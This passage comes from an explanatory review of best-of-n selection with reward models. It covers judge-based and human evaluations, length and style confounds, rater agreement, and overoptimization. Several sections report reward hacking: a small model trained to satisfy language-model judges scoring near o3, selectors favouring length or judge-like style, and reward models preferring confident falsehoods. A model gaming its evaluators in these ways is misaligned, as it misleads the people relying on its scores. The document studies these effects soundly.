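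In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses per prompt from GPT-4o-mini and from the small open model Qwen3-4B. They compared a standard scoring model with PaTaRM, which writes criteria for each prompt and then grades the response against them. Both kinds of reward model were built on Qwen3 and trained on the same data. GPT-4.1 judged the selected responses against those of GPT-4.1-nano, and the baseline was a random choice from the eight.

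These experiments use different third models, so their gains in percentage points are hard to compare. The last column of the table gives each gain as an approximate head-to-head win rate over the baseline, calculated with the odds formula given earlier.

| Chatbot and selector | n | Third model | Baseline | Selected | Implied win rate over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraLM-13B, UltraRM | 2 | text-davinci-003 | 76.5% | 84.6% | 63% |
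| UltraLM-13B, UltraRM | 16 | text-davinci-003 | 76.5% | 91.5% | 77% |
| Tulu 2 13B, PairRM | 16 | text-davinci-003 | 88.1% | 91.1% | 58% |
| Tulu 2 13B, PairRM | 16 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.1% | 13.8% | 59% |
| WizardLM-13B, Self-J | 32 | text-davinci-003 | 89.2% | 92.5% | 60% |
| WizardLM-13B, Self-J | 32 | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.0% | 15.9% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard 14B | 8 | GPT-4.1-nano | 57.9% | 60.3% | 52% |
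| GPT-4o-mini, PaTaRM 14B | 8 | GPT-4.1-nano | 57.9% | 61.2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, standard 14B | 8 | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.2% | 15.7% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, PaTaRM 14B | 8 | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.2% | 20.3% | 61% |

Every selector gained something, but most of the implied win rates are between 52% and 61%. By the selectors' own scores, their choices would beat a fresh sample 89% of the time with eight responses and 97% with 32. So most of the gain implied by the reward models' own scores disappears when a language model judges. The two results for Self-J agree closely despite the very different third models, and so do the two for PairRM, which suggests that the conversion is reasonable.

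UltraRM is the exception at 77%, or about 72% if the leaderboard score is the baseline. It is also the selector trained directly on the judge's ratings.

In a 2026 experiment, Zhao and Jun used judges that were further removed from the selector. They built their reward models on Google's Gemma 2 and used them to choose among eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two outside reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, then scored the choices. According to both judges, the researchers' way of collecting training data led to higher-scoring choices than five alternatives did at all three data budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. An improvement in one reward model can therefore carry over to judges built on another pretrained model. But both judges were built on Llama 3.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges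 would be. The experiment also compares selectors only with each other, so it doesn't measure the gain over a single response.

### A shared taste for length and formatting

The main objection to these results is that the selector and the judge may both give higher scores for the same superficial features. If both score long answers with many headings higher, the selected answers will do better with the judge whether or not they help users more.

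Choosing by length alone could produce gains about as large as those in the table. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, counted how often the preferred response was the longer one in several preference datasets. It was longer in 56% of pairs in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, and in 59% of pairs in Anthropic's human data on helpfulness. Under the normal model, a rule that agrees with a judge on 56% to 59% of pairs correlates with that judge's ratings at about 0.19 to 0.28. The longest of 16 responses would then win about 59% to 64% of comparisons with a single response. PairRM's implied win rates, also with 16 responses, are 58% and 59%.

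This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because the pairs in UltraFeedback come from different models, and responses from one chatbot may vary less in length. In the Pythia experiments described earlier, best-of-8 barely changed the average length. Longer answers can also be better because they contain more of what the user needs. Still, the calculation shows that a selector that mainly measures length could produce an uncorrected win rate of 58% or 60%.

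A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a response if both were equally long. Song and colleagues' AlpacaEval results, described earlier, include this correction. Choosing with the better of their two reward models still gained only 2 points over an average sample, which implies a head-to-head win rate of about 52%. The uncorrected tests used a different chatbot and different reward models, so the correction alone may not explain the smaller gain.

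Style control extends the correction to formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. It can only remove the effects of features that someone has thought to measure. In an example from reinforcement learning, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to satisfy a language-model judge. It then tested the model on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of difficult user requests where another language model judges the responses. With style control, the small model scored 90.8% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much larger o3. It also scored 86.2% on a set of hard prompts that includes software engineering and mathematics.

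The 8-billion-parameter model probably learned to write what language-model judges reward, in ways the style correction did not capture, rather than becoming nearly as good as o3. Best-of-n optimizes much less strongly than reinforcement learning, because it can only choose among responses the chatbot already writes. But a high style-controlled score does not prove quality with either method.

### Shared labels and related models

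A selector and a judge can also agree because they learned from the same labels. Le and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. The table shows how often the models picked the response labeled as preferred in each dataset.

| Test data | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% and 71.3% |
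| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 61.0% and 64.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 71.5% and 73.5% |

If we use the normal model to convert these accuracies into correlations, we can roughly estimate that a reward model trained on another dataset would achieve 52% to 89% of the gain of one trained on the judge's own labels. The labels are not the only cause of this loss, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

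The researchers also tested best-of-4 directly, by measuring how often their reward models chose the response that GPT-4 had rated highest of the four for each UltraFeedback prompt. Reward models whose training was ultimately based on human choices in HelpSteer3 or Anthropic Helpful did so on 44% to 49% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. A reward model can therefore agree with GPT-4 without being trained on GPT-4's ratings. However, four different chatbots wrote the responses to each prompt, so some of the success may come from recognizing the better chatbot.

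A judge trained on the same labels as the reward model can also miss a decline in quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning and used both PaLM 2 and T5-XXL to judge the responses. PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases in which further training made responses worse. T5-XXL had been trained on the same preferences as the reward models and probably shared some of their mistakes.

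Some language models may also give higher scores to text from related models. This bias matters less for best-of-n than for a leaderboard, because the selected response and the baseline come from the same chatbot. If the judge scores that chatbot's general style highly, both responses benefit and the gain stays roughly the same. The bias inflates the gain only if the selector tends to pick the responses that more closely resemble the judge's own writing.

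Self-J gives some evidence that this happens. Ye and Ng trained it on a chatbot's grades for its own responses, combined with a measure of how similar each response was to GPT-4's answer to the same question. They also trained a version on the similarity measure alone. With best-of-32, the similarity-only version raised WizardLM-13B's win rate by 1.7 points against text-davinci-003 and by 2.4 points against GPT-4 Turbo, which is 51% and 63% of the full version's gains. Picking responses that resemble GPT-4's was therefore enough to produce over half of the gain when GPT-4 was the judge. But GPT-4's answers were often good, so resembling them may also be a sign of quality, and the experiment can't show whether the responses were better or GPT-4 favored responses like its own.

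The judge's prompt may strengthen this effect. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the standard Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to write its own answer first and then compare both responses with it. This should help when a question has a correct answer and the judge can find it. On an open-ended request, the judge may favour whichever response is closer to its own.

A simple check is to use a second judge from another company. Cui and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet repeat 266 of GPT-4's comparisons for a version of UltraLM-13B that they had trained by reinforcement learning with UltraRM. The trained model's average win rate was 76.1% according to Claude and 67.3% according to GPT-4, so GPT-4 did not rate it more favorably than Claude did, even though it was trained indirectly on GPT-4's ratings. The comparison covers only the trained model, so it does not show how large the gain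 over the original would be with Claude as judge. UltraRM also matched 65.2% of the human choices in the WebGPT data, which it had not been trained on.

### Tasks with checkable answers

When a program checks the responses, preferences shared by the reward model and the judge cannot explain a gain. Jian and colleagues included IFEval, whose 541 prompts set requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. The table compares gains on IFEval, measured by the share of prompts where the response met every requirement, with gains on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Both are in percentage points over a random choice from the same eight responses.

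| Selector | GPT-4o-mini, IFEval | GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B, IFEval | Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +10.0 | +0.5 |
| PaTaRM 8B | +1.1 | +2.0 | +12.0 | +5.8 |
| Standard 14B | +1.9 | +2.4 | +8.9 | +1.4 |
| PaTaRM 14B | +2.4 | +3.3 | +12.0 | +6.1 |

All eight IFEval results are positive. The gains are small for GPT-4o-mini, between 6 and 13 prompts out of 541, and larger for Qwen3-4B, between 48 and 65. The researchers cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, so part of Qwen3-4B's gain may come from avoiding unfinished responses, which would still benefit a user.

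Gains are larger on other checkable tasks. In Song and colleagues' tests, selection added roughly 20 points on school mathematics, so reward models can clearly detect some real differences in quality.

These gains do not measure how much of the improvement on open-ended requests is real, because counting words is very different from judging which of two condolence letters is kinder. Choosing among Qwen3-4B's responses with the standard 8B reward model also gained 10 points on IFEval but only half a point on AlpacaEval, so success on one kind of task is a poor guide to success on another.

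Checkable tasks can also expose judges' errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) sampled 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and compared language-model judges' verdicts with unit test results. Selection inflated the verdicts of judges from several model families, so agreement between families did not guarantee that a program worked. A judge could rate the same selected programs too high or too low, depending on whether its instructions were lenient or strict.

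The same experiment tested judges of different sizes that committed to their own solution before reading the program. This helped every judge that could solve the problems, but it made the smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, less accurate because it could not solve them. Writing an answer first, as the Arena-Hard prompt requires, is therefore sensible for a capable judge when the question has a correct answer. The result does not extend to requests where the only standard is what people prefer.

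## Whether people prefer the selected response

In 2021, people preferred the best of 64 WebGPT answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Raters compared the two answers with each other rather than with a third model's answer, so the result measures the gain directly. Nakano and colleagues used their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. They show the uncertainty only as error bars on a graph and do not give the number of comparisons.

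Reinforcement learning on the same reward model raised the preference rate to only 58%. On the logistic scale, the two rates correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so selection gained more than twice as much. This may be because the reward model was trained mostly on answers from the original model, with and without selection, and on fewer answers of the kind that reinforcement learning produces.

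These comparisons depended heavily on how the baseline was tuned. Nakano and colleagues tuned the original model's training time and temperature, partly with human ratings, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between that model and the version trained by reinforcement learning. Selection would probably also have looked better against a carelessly tuned baseline.

### Why people give 68% and the reward model 98.5%

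The reward model scores the best of 64 answers above a fresh answer in 64 of 65 comparisons, or 98.5% of the time, which is 48.5 points above 50%. People prefer the selected answer 68% of the time, which is 18 points above 50%, so transfer, the ratio of the human margin to the reward model's, is 37%.

The normal model gives a rough estimate of how well the reward model ranked the answers. A correlation of 0.28 between score and quality would produce a 68% win rate if raters always recognized the better answer.

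Real raters disagree, however, and this also lowers the win rate. Two WebGPT raters agreed on 73% of comparisons. Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability q and they make mistakes independently. Then

chance that two raters agree = q² + (1 − q)²,

which equals 73% when q is 0.84. If the selected answer is really better in a share w of comparisons, these raters will prefer it at a rate of

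observed win rate = 0.84 × w + 0.16 × (1 − w).

An observed rate of 68% then implies that w is about 76%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.42. With the same raters, a perfect selector would win only 83% of the time. The correction from 68% to 76% is probably somewhat too large, because people make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better than the other.

Nakano and colleagues' second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted human preference rates well when the best response was chosen from up to 64. They expected it to overestimate the gain with far more responses, because selection would eventually favor responses that the second model also overrated. The second model had learned from the same group of raters, so its accuracy here does not show that it could predict other people's preferences.

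### Answers that come with quotations

Two DeepMind systems from 2022 gave raters evidence to check. One of them, GopherCite, has 280 billion parameters and supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

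The table gives the percentage of answers that passed both tests, with 90% intervals. The short factual questions came from Natural Questions, a public dataset, and the questions asking for explanations came from ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

| Model and questions | n | First answer | Selected answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 115 short questions | 64 | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | +29.6 |
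| Supervised, Wikipedia only, 115 short questions | 64 | 58.3 ± 7.6 | 74.8 ± 6.7 | +16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 115 short questions | 64 | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 74.8 ± 6.7 | +13.9 |
| Supervised, 121 explanations | 64 | 36.4 ± 7.2 | 57.9 ± 7.4 | +21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 121 explanations | 16 | 46.3 ± 7.5 | 66.9 ± 7.0 | +20.6 |

All five gains are larger than their margins of error, which are about 10 points if the two rates in each row are treated as independent. If ties count as half, a user who cared only about these two criteria would prefer the selected answer to the first one 57% to 65% of the time. That is a little below WebGPT's 68%, though raters in the two studies answered different questions.

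Part of the gain comes from the search results. GopherCite writes each answer from a single document and works through the documents in turn, so choosing among 64 answers also means choosing among sources. The supervised model gained less when it could use only Wikipedia. The researchers chose pool sizes of 64 and 16 because these had done best in their own tests, so the reported results may be slightly too high.

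Selecting the best answer doesn't help when every answer in the pool is bad. Menick and colleagues therefore used the same reward model to set a minimum score, and the system replied "I don't know" when no answer reached it. When the system answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, more than 90% of its answers to short questions and more than 80% of its explanations passed both tests.

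In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters that could search the web. Sparrow wrote eight responses, four using search results and four without them, and then chose one with its reward models. Without this selection, it searched only if it gave a search a higher probability than a direct reply as the next turn.

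Raters marked the turns that needed evidence. The table shows how often Sparrow gave evidence on those turns and how often the raters then found the response plausible and supported. The last column is the product of the two rates.

| Version | Gave evidence | Passed, if evidence given | Passed, all such turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, 1 → 8 responses | 70% → 88% | 70% → 71% | 49% → 62% |
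| Supervised, 1 → 8 | 84% → 91% | 57% → 76% | 48% → 69% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2 → 8 | 87% → 84% | 68% → 78% | 59% → 66% |

For the prompted version, selection seems to have gained only one point among responses with evidence. But it also led the model to give evidence more often, and the gain is 13 points over all the turns that needed evidence. Selection therefore improved the decision to search and, for the supervised version, the quality of the evidence.

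Each version has a moderate sample of 174 to 364 rated turns. The paper describes its margins as 90% intervals, but they are the size of one standard error, so the correct 90% intervals are about 1.6 times as wide. The supervised version's gain from 57% to 76% is still clear, with a margin of about 6 points.

Glaese and colleagues also asked which response people preferred. Raters chose between the tested model's response and those of two prompted baselines, one that always searched and one that never did. Selection raised the preference rate for all three versions, but the paper gives the size of the increase only in a graph.

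### Conversations and everyday instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested selection in open conversations with an early Anthropic assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and picked the more helpful response at each turn. The researchers compared pools of 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses. The assistant and the reward model each had 52 billion parameters.

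Responses chosen from larger pools clearly did better. The researchers graph the results as Elo scores, which come from a chess rating system that turns wins and losses into points, and do not list the win rates. They also discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure, which tends to exaggerate a lead. If 45% of workers prefer the selected response, 30% prefer the baseline and 25% are unsure, the win rate is 57.5% with ties counted as half but 60% without them.

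The crowdworkers saw the two responses only once both were complete, so that they would not favor the faster model. The test therefore compares quality fairly, but it leaves out the delay that selection adds for real users.

A Stanford experiment used shorter tasks, such as listing skills or explaining the causes of the Great Depression. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could replace human raters when researchers compare training methods. They started from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and ran each method twice, once with human preferences and once with preferences simulated by OpenAI's models. People judged the results based on human preferences, while language models judged those based on simulated preferences. Both compared responses to 805 instructions with those of the OpenAI model text-davinci-003.

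| Method | Human win rate | Simulated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 55.1 ± 1.7% | 46.8 ± 1.8% |
| Best-of-n | 50.7 ± 1.8% | 45.0 ± 1.7% |
| Training on selected responses | 45.7 ± 1.7% | 41.9 ± 1.7% |
| Original model, one response | 44.3 ± 1.7% | 36.7 ± 1.7% |

When people judged the responses, selection gained 6.4 points over a single response. By the odds formula given earlier, this implies that the selected response would beat a single response about 56% of the time, compared with 59% with the simulated judges. The margins are one standard error, so the gain with human judges is about two and a half times its standard error.

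The table of results gives the pool size as 1,024, but the 50.7% may come from a pool of 16. Another table in the paper gives a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16, and the researchers write elsewhere that about 16 responses worked best.

Training the chatbot on its selected responses, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, kept little of the gain in human preference. Reinforcement learning did slightly better than selection, but the 4.4-point difference is less than two standard errors. Bai and colleagues likewise estimated, very roughly, that their best reinforcement learning models were at least as good as choosing the best of 64 responses. Selection's large advantage in WebGPT may therefore depend on the web-browsing task.

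Human and simulated judges ranked the methods in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over all the systems tested, including several that the researchers had not trained. The table shows that a researcher who used only simulated feedback would have reached similar conclusions about which method works best. But each column involves separately trained models, so the table does not show how two judges rate the same selected responses.

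This agreement depended on how the simulation worked. Dubois and colleagues combined 13 simulated raters and, for the training data, flipped a quarter of their choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. When they instead used a single GPT-4 prompt for both training and judging, best-of-1024 appeared much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results. Yet GPT-4 with one prompt agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another person did (65% and 66%). A simulated judge can therefore agree with people on individual comparisons as often as another person does and still give a misleading estimate of how much selection helps.

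### How much of the human gain is length

In the version trained on human preferences, selection made the responses much longer. A single response averaged 278 characters, compared with 479 for best-of-4, 565 for best-of-16 and 680 for best-of-128. The AlpacaFarm raters preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time and preferred responses with lists 69% of the time. The simulated judges had similar preferences, at 64% and 63%.

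Under the normal model, a rule that agrees with raters on 62% of pairs has a correlation of 0.37 with their preferences. The longest of 16 responses would then beat a single response about 68% of the time, more than the 56% AlpacaFarm's selector achieved. This calculation overestimates the benefit of length, because people stop preferring longer responses at some point. But it shows that the raters' preference for length is strong enough to explain the whole gain.

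The extra length may also have helped, because the original model often wrote very short replies, such as a one-line list of the causes of stress. Dubois and colleagues still found false claims in the longer responses of their trained models and could not tell whether the methods had improved accuracy. A human win rate would be more informative if researchers also reported it for pairs in which the two responses have similar lengths.

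### A field experiment with a companion chatbot

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested selection on users, who can leave when they like, rather than on raters paid to work through a set of tasks. The users were on the Chai app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the app's developer had trained further on novels. In most experiments it generated four candidate responses, and the app showed the user the one that a reward model scored highest.

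The reward model learned from users' behavior instead of from paid comparisons. In the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions, each to predict a different outcome: the conversation continues, the user does not ask for a replacement response, or both. They assigned new users to the chatbot with one of these versions or without a reward model, with at least 10,000 people in each group, and followed them for 30 days. Day-30 retention is the share of users who talked to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

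| Event the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Replacement requests | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1 ± 4.4% |
| No replacement request | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7 ± 4.5% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3 ± 4.5% |

All the changes are relative to the chatbot without a reward model. If 10% of that chatbot's users had returned on day 30, a 30.3% increase would mean that about 13% of the selection group did. The researchers do not give the retention rates. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that combining the events was better than predicting replacement requests alone.

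In shorter experiments, increasing the pool from four candidates to eight lengthened conversations by 6.9 ± 1.3%, and increasing it from four to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. When the researchers deliberately added one second of delay, conversations became 3.0% shorter, and two seconds made them 6.1% shorter. A delay of just over two seconds would therefore cancel the benefit of going from four candidates to eight. The company stayed with four because of the delay and cost of larger pools.

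Another test suggests that avoiding bad responses mattered more than finding excellent ones. Users sometimes rated a response from one to four stars, and 84% of those ratings were four stars. Selecting responses with a reward model that predicted whether a response would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and using one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, each give or take about 2.5 percentage points. Using a model that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be chance.

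Even a small reward model lengthened conversations. In a further experiment, one with 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size, lengthened them by 28%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters by 33%. The researchers estimated that increasing the training data tenfold helped more than twice as much as increasing the number of parameters tenfold. The benefit also carried over to a differently trained version of GPT-J.

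Parts of the paper are unfinished. Some results still have the placeholder "X%", an editing note remains in the text, and one table appears twice. The retention results are the same in the text and the table, but the finer details may be unreliable.

Even if the retention figures are exact, higher retention does not necessarily mean that the chatbot served users better. Someone may return to a companion chatbot because they enjoy its company, or because it has become a habit they would rather break. In the table, the label that lengthened conversations the most also raised retention the least, so two measures of engagement can rank the labels differently. For a chatbot that answers questions, a short conversation may even mean that the user got what they needed.

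### Whose preference counts

In the tests with paid raters, small groups of people supplied most of the judgments, and researchers chose them in different ways.

| Project | Raters | How the researchers chose them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 contractors, mostly with a degree | Paid trial and manual checks | 73% with each other, 74% with researchers |
| GopherCite | Paid contractors | 85% agreement with the researchers, for those who supplied training data | Used for screening |
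| Anthropic's assistant | US crowdworkers and freelancers | Quality of their writing | About 63% with researchers |
| AlpacaFarm | 16 crowdworkers | More than 70% agreement with the researchers | 66% with the majority of other raters |

Screening raters for agreement with the researchers makes the results less noisy but also closer to the researchers' own tastes. Bai and colleagues avoided this by letting workers decide what "helpful" meant, and accepted lower agreement. Predictions from their largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did. This can happen because a reward model learns from many people's choices, so some of their mistakes cancel out.

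A few raters can dominate the results. Five contractors supplied about half of the WebGPT data, and at one stage about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data for Anthropic's assistant. If one of them strongly likes lists, hundreds of comparisons will reflect that taste. A confidence interval that treats each comparison as independent will then be too narrow, so researchers should resample raters as well as prompts.

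WebGPT's reward model learned from the same kind of rater who later judged its selections, so the 68% measures how well its selections satisfy that kind of rater. Users may want something different. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.42 with raters' preferences, which have a correlation of 0.7 with users' preferences. If the scores are related to users' preferences only through the raters' preferences, their correlation with users' preferences is 0.42 × 0.7, or about 0.29. The answer the model picks from 64 would then be better than a single answer about 76% of the time by the raters' standards, but about 69% by the users'.

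Nakano and colleagues hired new raters for one comparison because they worried that their detailed criteria might not match those of real users. The new raters received short instructions and saw the answers without references. They preferred the best of 64 WebGPT answers to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. In a separate comparison with answers that people had written using the same browser, the trained raters preferred the best of 64 in 56% of cases. These results don't show whether new raters would see the same gain from selection, because the two groups compared the selected answers with different alternatives, and neither comparison included a WebGPT answer generated without selection.

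The instructions given to raters also matter. Glaese and colleagues asked people whether conversations with a prompted baseline model broke any of several specific rules, such as not giving financial advice, or one general rule against harm. Agreement between raters was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sparrow's selector combined a preference score with the predicted chance that each rule had been followed. The researchers noted that many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked with the rules and might have unknowingly chosen responses that broke them.

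None of these tests used specialists as judges, such as doctors for medical answers. On technical questions, specialists might see a larger gain than other people if the reward model tends to choose correct answers, or a smaller one if it tends to choose answers that only look thorough.

### What older tests leave open about current chatbots

The tests above date from 2021 to 2023 and used chatbots far weaker than those of 2026, so they do not show whether people would prefer a current chatbot's selected response to its ordinary one, or by how much.

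Reward models have improved since then, which should increase the gain. But chatbots have improved too, and a strong one may write several good responses to an ordinary request, leaving people little reason to prefer one over another. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate when both responses had high scores. They gave several possible explanations: good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the training data contained fewer of them.

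The language-model judgments described earlier suggest that the gain for newer chatbots may be small. For GPT-4o-mini, they implied that a response selected from eight would have a win rate of only 52% to 53% over a random one. Human raters would need to make about 2,200 comparisons, one per prompt, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53% at the 5% significance level. For a true win rate of 68%, they would need only about 60.

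Such a test would be affordable for simple requests. AlpacaFarm's 805 judgments cost $242, so 2,200 would cost about $660. WebGPT's more careful comparisons took about ten minutes each, so 2,200 would take about 370 hours. The cheaper method can show which response people like at first sight, but raters who spend a minute on each pair will not check many facts.

### Whether raters notice false but persuasive answers

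Selection can favor a false answer even if many raters notice the error. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one confidently makes a false claim. If 40% of raters notice the error and prefer the accurate answer, while the other 60% prefer the more confident one, a reward model trained on their choices will score the false answer 0.41 points higher. Best-of-n will then choose it over the accurate one every time. Similar raters would prefer the chosen answer 60% of the time, so it would count as an improvement in a test of human preference.

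Some raters missed or ignored obvious errors. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have checked with one click. The reward model trained on such choices also made confident mistakes. In one test, it strongly preferred a detailed but wrong explanation of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". The explanation gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The researchers had written the explanation themselves, so it may have been unlike the reward model's training data.

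References make claims easier to check, but raters can still miss errors. WebGPT's raters judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, and were not asked to investigate further. Nakano and colleagues found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications. They also warned that this procedure rewards a model for picking sources that raters find convincing, even if they do not fairly represent the evidence.

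A response selected by a reward model can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, WebGPT's best-of-64 answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. When asked whether someone who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, the system replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". GopherCite's answers rarely counted as truthful on the same test, even though raters often found them plausible and supported. The quotation that supports an answer can come from an unreliable page or a work of fiction.

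The person asking may be especially unlikely to notice an inaccurate answer. In a small experiment with 60 questions, Nakano and colleagues found signs that WebGPT answered less accurately when the question assumed a false belief, as in asking why the government faked the moon landing. A user who already holds the belief may well prefer the answer that confirms it.

Glaese and colleagues checked facts separately from preferences, which is more reliable. They collected 100 conversations in which Sparrow chose from eight responses and 100 with a prompted version that did not search or select, then compared the claims with outside sources. They rated 63% of Sparrow's answers fully true, against 44% for the prompted version. The two systems differed in training, search and selection, so the improvement cannot be credited to selection alone.

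## How many responses to sample before the gain stalls, reverses or costs too much

A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent response, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the reward model scores above all the others. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest score, so beyond some pool size the harm from bad responses can outweigh the gain from excellent ones. The reward model's score then keeps rising while quality stalls or falls; this is called overoptimization.

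### How a rare error takes over

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's responses to a prompt are good, 69.5% are mediocre and 0.5% are bad. The reward model gives every good response a score of 2 and every mediocre one a score of 1, but it wrongly gives the bad ones a score of 3. Best-of-n returns a good response when the pool contains at least one good response and no overrated one, so

P(good response) = 0.995^n − 0.695^n.

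| n | Returns a good response | Returns an overrated response | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 74.7% | 2.0% | 1.79 |
| 16 | 92.0% | 7.7% | 2.07 |
| 64 | 72.6% | 27.4% | 2.27 |
| 400 | 13.5% | 86.5% | 2.87 |

Sampling n = 12 responses works best, giving a good response 92.9% of the time. With n = 400, the user gets a good response less often than without selection, although the mean score is the highest in the table. This happens even though the reward model misorders fewer than 1% of random pairs.

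Real reward models make errors of this kind. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories and are not asking for advice. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters still scored the version with the question higher 65.7% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion did so 25.5% of the time. The larger model did worse on another test, scoring a post's title written twice above the same title written once in 41.6% of cases, compared with 15.4% for the smaller model.

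### Human ratings of pools of up to 2,048 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also had people rate summaries chosen from pools of up to 2,048, all written by a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They selected the summaries using ROUGE, the two main reward models, and an earlier version of the smaller reward model trained on about 75% as much data.

Selecting by ROUGE worked worst. The quality of the chosen summaries appeared to peak at a smaller n and a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then seemed to fall much faster. ROUGE scores matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from similar models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 under the normal model. That model predicts small but steady gains from such a selector, so it fails to describe what happens in very large pools. The paper plots the curves but doesn't list the win rates, so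 the curves are better evidence for choosing a selector than for choosing n.

A separate graph in the same paper shows a much worse decline, but it comes from reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model. People's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One model in that experiment had a divergence of 250 from the original. Best-of-2,048 has a divergence of at most 6.6, and reaching 250 would take about 10^109 responses. The decline is therefore weak evidence about best-of-n at any practical size.

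However, divergence from the original model is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated the two about equally when both had reached the same average reward-model score, even though reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring such curves precisely takes very many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. Each smaller model then chose among responses from a chatbot with 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold model scored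 the choices.

For best-of-n, the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

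The formula implies a slow decline, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gain peaks at n = 64, the gain at other values of n is as follows, whatever the size of α.

| n | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 43% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 16 | 94% |
| 64 | 100% |
| 256 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 60,000 | 40% |

A developer who is unsure where the gain peaks should therefore choose a small n. In this example, sampling 16 responses gives 94% of the peak gain with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the peak, and going from 64 to 256 quadruples the compute and lowers the gain.

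Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of error. Normally distributed noise in the scores reduces the gain but never makes it fall as more responses are sampled, as in the normal model described earlier. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting the highest-scoring response then favors answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

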